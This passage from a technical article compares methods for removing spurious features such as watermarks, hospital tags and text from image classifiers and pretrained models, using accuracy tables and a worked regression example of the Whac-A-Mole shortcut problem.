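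This resembles fine-tuning on de-biased target data, but the developer doesn't have to know the misleading feature in advance. Accuracies in percent, averaged over each class with and without the misleading feature, were:

| Method | Smiling faces (copyright tag) | Cancer in tissue (hospital) | Follicle type (size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51.3 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
| Last-layer retraining on balanced data | 53.0 | 71.9 | 73.3 |
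| Projection | 65.9 | 72.1 | 76.6 |
| Penalty on the artefact's direction | 68.7 | 81.3 | 79.8 |
| Generated counterexamples | 79.6 | 78.7 | 83.9 |

A classifier that relied entirely on the copyright tag would be right on only two of the four groups, for an average accuracy of 50%. The uncorrected smile classifier scored close to that. Generated counterexamples worked best for faces and follicles, and the penalty method, a later version of Class Artifact Compensation, worked best for cancer.

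Bender and colleagues gave the older methods perfect labels for the misleading feature, which favours those methods in the comparison. The new method also had an advantage, because its teacher in most experiments was a second network trained on data without the artificial correlation. A developer who had such a network could use it instead. The researchers tested a human teacher only on synthetic pictures of squares, where the method also worked. When the teacher answered at random, the classifier did no better than guessing, so the gain came from the teacher's knowledge and not merely from the extra images.

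The method also depends heavily on the image generator. For cancer, one alternative generator left accuracy unchanged at 55.3%, and two others lowered it to 48.4% and 50.8%.

The results for a pretrained model are more modest. With a new last layer trained on UNI, a pathology foundation model, generated counterexamples raised the average from 70.6% to 75.2%, while the much simpler last-layer retraining reached 73.6%. Fine-tuning UNI gave scores of 67.9% without correction, 70.6% with counterexamples and 68.3% with last-layer retraining. In both cases the target data contained the correlation between hospital and cancer, so the experiment doesn't test a feature that comes only from pretraining.

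### Pruning when nobody knows the artefact

Linhardt and colleagues address the hardest case, in which a developer has someone else's model and a small set of clean images on which it seems to work correctly. No one knows what the artefact is, and none of the images contains it. Their method weakens the parts of the network that these images don't activate.

For a weight *w* that receives an activation *a*, a simplified version of their objective is to minimise

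average of *a*²(*w* − *w*_old)² + λ*w*².

The first term keeps the network's behaviour on the clean images close to the original, while the second shrinks the weight. Setting the derivative to zero gives

*w* = *w*_old × A / (A + λ), where A is the average of *a*² on the clean images.

Suppose λ is 0.1. If a neuron that detects ribs has an average squared activation of 0.9, its outgoing weights keep 90% of their size. If a watermark neuron has an average of 0.001, its weights keep only 1%, so a weight of 2.0 falls to 0.02. Fine-tuning on the same images could leave that weight almost unchanged.

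This pruning would keep a neuron that detects both ribs and watermarks, so Linhardt and colleagues also developed a version that first finds the main directions in which the clean images' activations vary, then prunes the other directions. This version can separate mixed features better, although not completely.

They tested both versions with up to 700 clean images per class. In the handwritten digit experiment, 70% of the eights in the training data had a small mark. Adding that mark to every test image reduced the original model's accuracy by about 30%. After pruning, accuracy was virtually the same on marked and plain digits.

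The spurious feature was harder to remove in skin lesion classification. Some harmless moles were photographed with coloured patches beside them, and a network pretrained on ImageNet had learned during fine-tuning to associate the patches with harmless moles, although only 1.5% of the mole images had them. The version that prunes directions was the only method to raise accuracy on images with patches by more than 10 points, and it kept the accuracy on clean images. Further fine-tuning on clean images improved accuracy on clean images but barely changed it on images with patches.

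The researchers also tested networks trained on ImageNet on watermarks in carton images. Pruning directions was the most robust method for telling cartons from crates and packets, but ordinary retraining was better at telling cartons from envelopes when every image had a watermark. No method improved on the original network for grey frames around images of mountain bikes. The frames had only a small effect on that network, so pruning did more harm than good.

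Pruning can also remove useful features that are rare in the clean images. After pruning, a network that detects blond hair found more blond people in groups it had often missed, such as men and people wearing neckties. But it found fewer in blurry photographs or among people wearing hats, where it apparently needed indirect cues. In medicine, pruning could similarly remove features needed to detect a rare disease if the clean images include few or no cases.

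Choosing how much to prune is also hard, because a developer who doesn't know the artefact can measure how much accuracy pruning loses but not how much it helps. Linhardt and colleagues suggest using the strongest pruning that lowers accuracy on clean validation images by no more than 1% to 5%. A developer could also overlay likely patterns, such as text, frames and coloured patches, on images to check that pruning helps before accepting the loss of accuracy.

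An experiment on film reviews suggests that pruning can work on language models too. The researchers added the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion" to a quarter of the positive reviews, then fine-tuned a small language model. When every test review contained the sentence, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 50%. After pruning, accuracy was 90.1% without the sentence and 88.8% with it.

In the same experiment, the model split "unrefined" into pieces, one of which was "fine", and it already treated that piece as a sign of a positive review. When the researchers left out the word "unrefined", the model didn't learn the shortcut. The target data contained the same correlation in both cases, so learning the shortcut seems to have depended on the model's inherited response to "fine".

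### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

Li and colleagues' Whac-A-Mole problem, in which suppressing one shortcut increases reliance on another, can arise even in a simple regression. Suppose a label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and three cues each equal the label plus independent noise. The noise has a variance of 1 for the object, 0.5 for the background and 1 for the watermark. The best weight for each cue by least squares is

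weight = (1 / its noise variance) / (1 + sum of 1 / noise variance over all cues).

The weights are 0.2 for the object, 0.4 for the background and 0.2 for the watermark. If the developer removes the background and refits the model, the weights of the object and the watermark both rise to 0.33. The model now relies more on the object, as intended, but its response to the watermark has also grown by two thirds.

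Li and colleagues train a separate last layer for each of several known shortcuts and combine these layers. This method does not address unknown shortcuts. Balancing the data for every shortcut at once also becomes difficult as the number of shortcuts grows. Two classes and five misleading features, each present or absent, produce 64 groups, so 1,000 images provide fewer than 16 per group on average and perhaps none for the rarest.

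Bender and colleagues argue that generated counterexamples avoid this fragmentation, because the generator can produce examples for groups that have few or no real images. The argument is reasonable, but each dataset in their main comparison has only one designated misleading feature, so those results don't show that the method avoids strengthening other misleading features.

Linhardt and colleagues note that their pruning method can only reduce the network's sensitivity, so it can't teach the network a new shortcut from the clean images. The regression example supports this, since the watermark's weight grew only when the developer refitted the model. Pruning loses this advantage if the developer trains a new last layer afterward.

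### Filtering the pretraining data

Preventing a source model from learning a feature would avoid the need to remove it later. For models that match images to captions, a data filter called T-MARS hides the text in each image and measures again how well the image matches its caption. It then discards the images that score poorly. T-MARS would probably discard a picture of a book title captioned with that title, but it would keep a photograph of a truck with a company name on its side if the caption also describes the truck.

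This should weaken the incentive to read, but it may not break the link between watermarks and cartons. A watermarked image of a carton captioned "cardboard box" still matches its caption when the watermark is hidden, so the filter would keep it. To break the link, the developer would have to remove the watermarked carton images, paint out the watermarks or add similar watermarks to other images.

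Each option has a drawback. Linhardt and colleagues report that 43.8% of ImageNet's carton training images contain a watermark or web address, so deleting those images would remove almost half the class. Painting out the marks could leave visible traces that become a new cue. Adding watermarks to other classes keeps all the images and removes the correlation, but the developer has to know about the watermark before pretraining. All three options also require retraining the source model, which only its developer may be able to afford.

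### Repairing the source model or each adapted model

Repairing the source model is most justified when many developers use it with frozen features and none of them needs the unwanted response. Pathology models that respond to differences between scanners are a good example, because few diagnostic tasks require knowing which scanner a hospital uses.

However, a repair to the source model may not last through full fine-tuning. If printed text predicts disease in the target data, the adapted model can learn to use it again. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that pretraining hardly helps against shortcuts in the target data, which suggests that this could happen easily. Developers therefore still need to run the overlay test on each adapted model and, if it reveals a problem, change the target data or retrain the last layer.

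Text also differs from scanner noise because some tasks, such as recognising medicine packages or road signs, depend on it. If the developer of a general-purpose model removed its text detectors, products for these tasks would become worse, though others could become safer. It would be better to keep the general model intact and publish a list of its text-sensitive features, so that developers of X-ray classifiers could remove those features from their own models.

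X-ray software sometimes needs to read the R or L that marks the patient's side. A separate program could read the marker and record the side, so that the disease classifier doesn't have to respond to letters.
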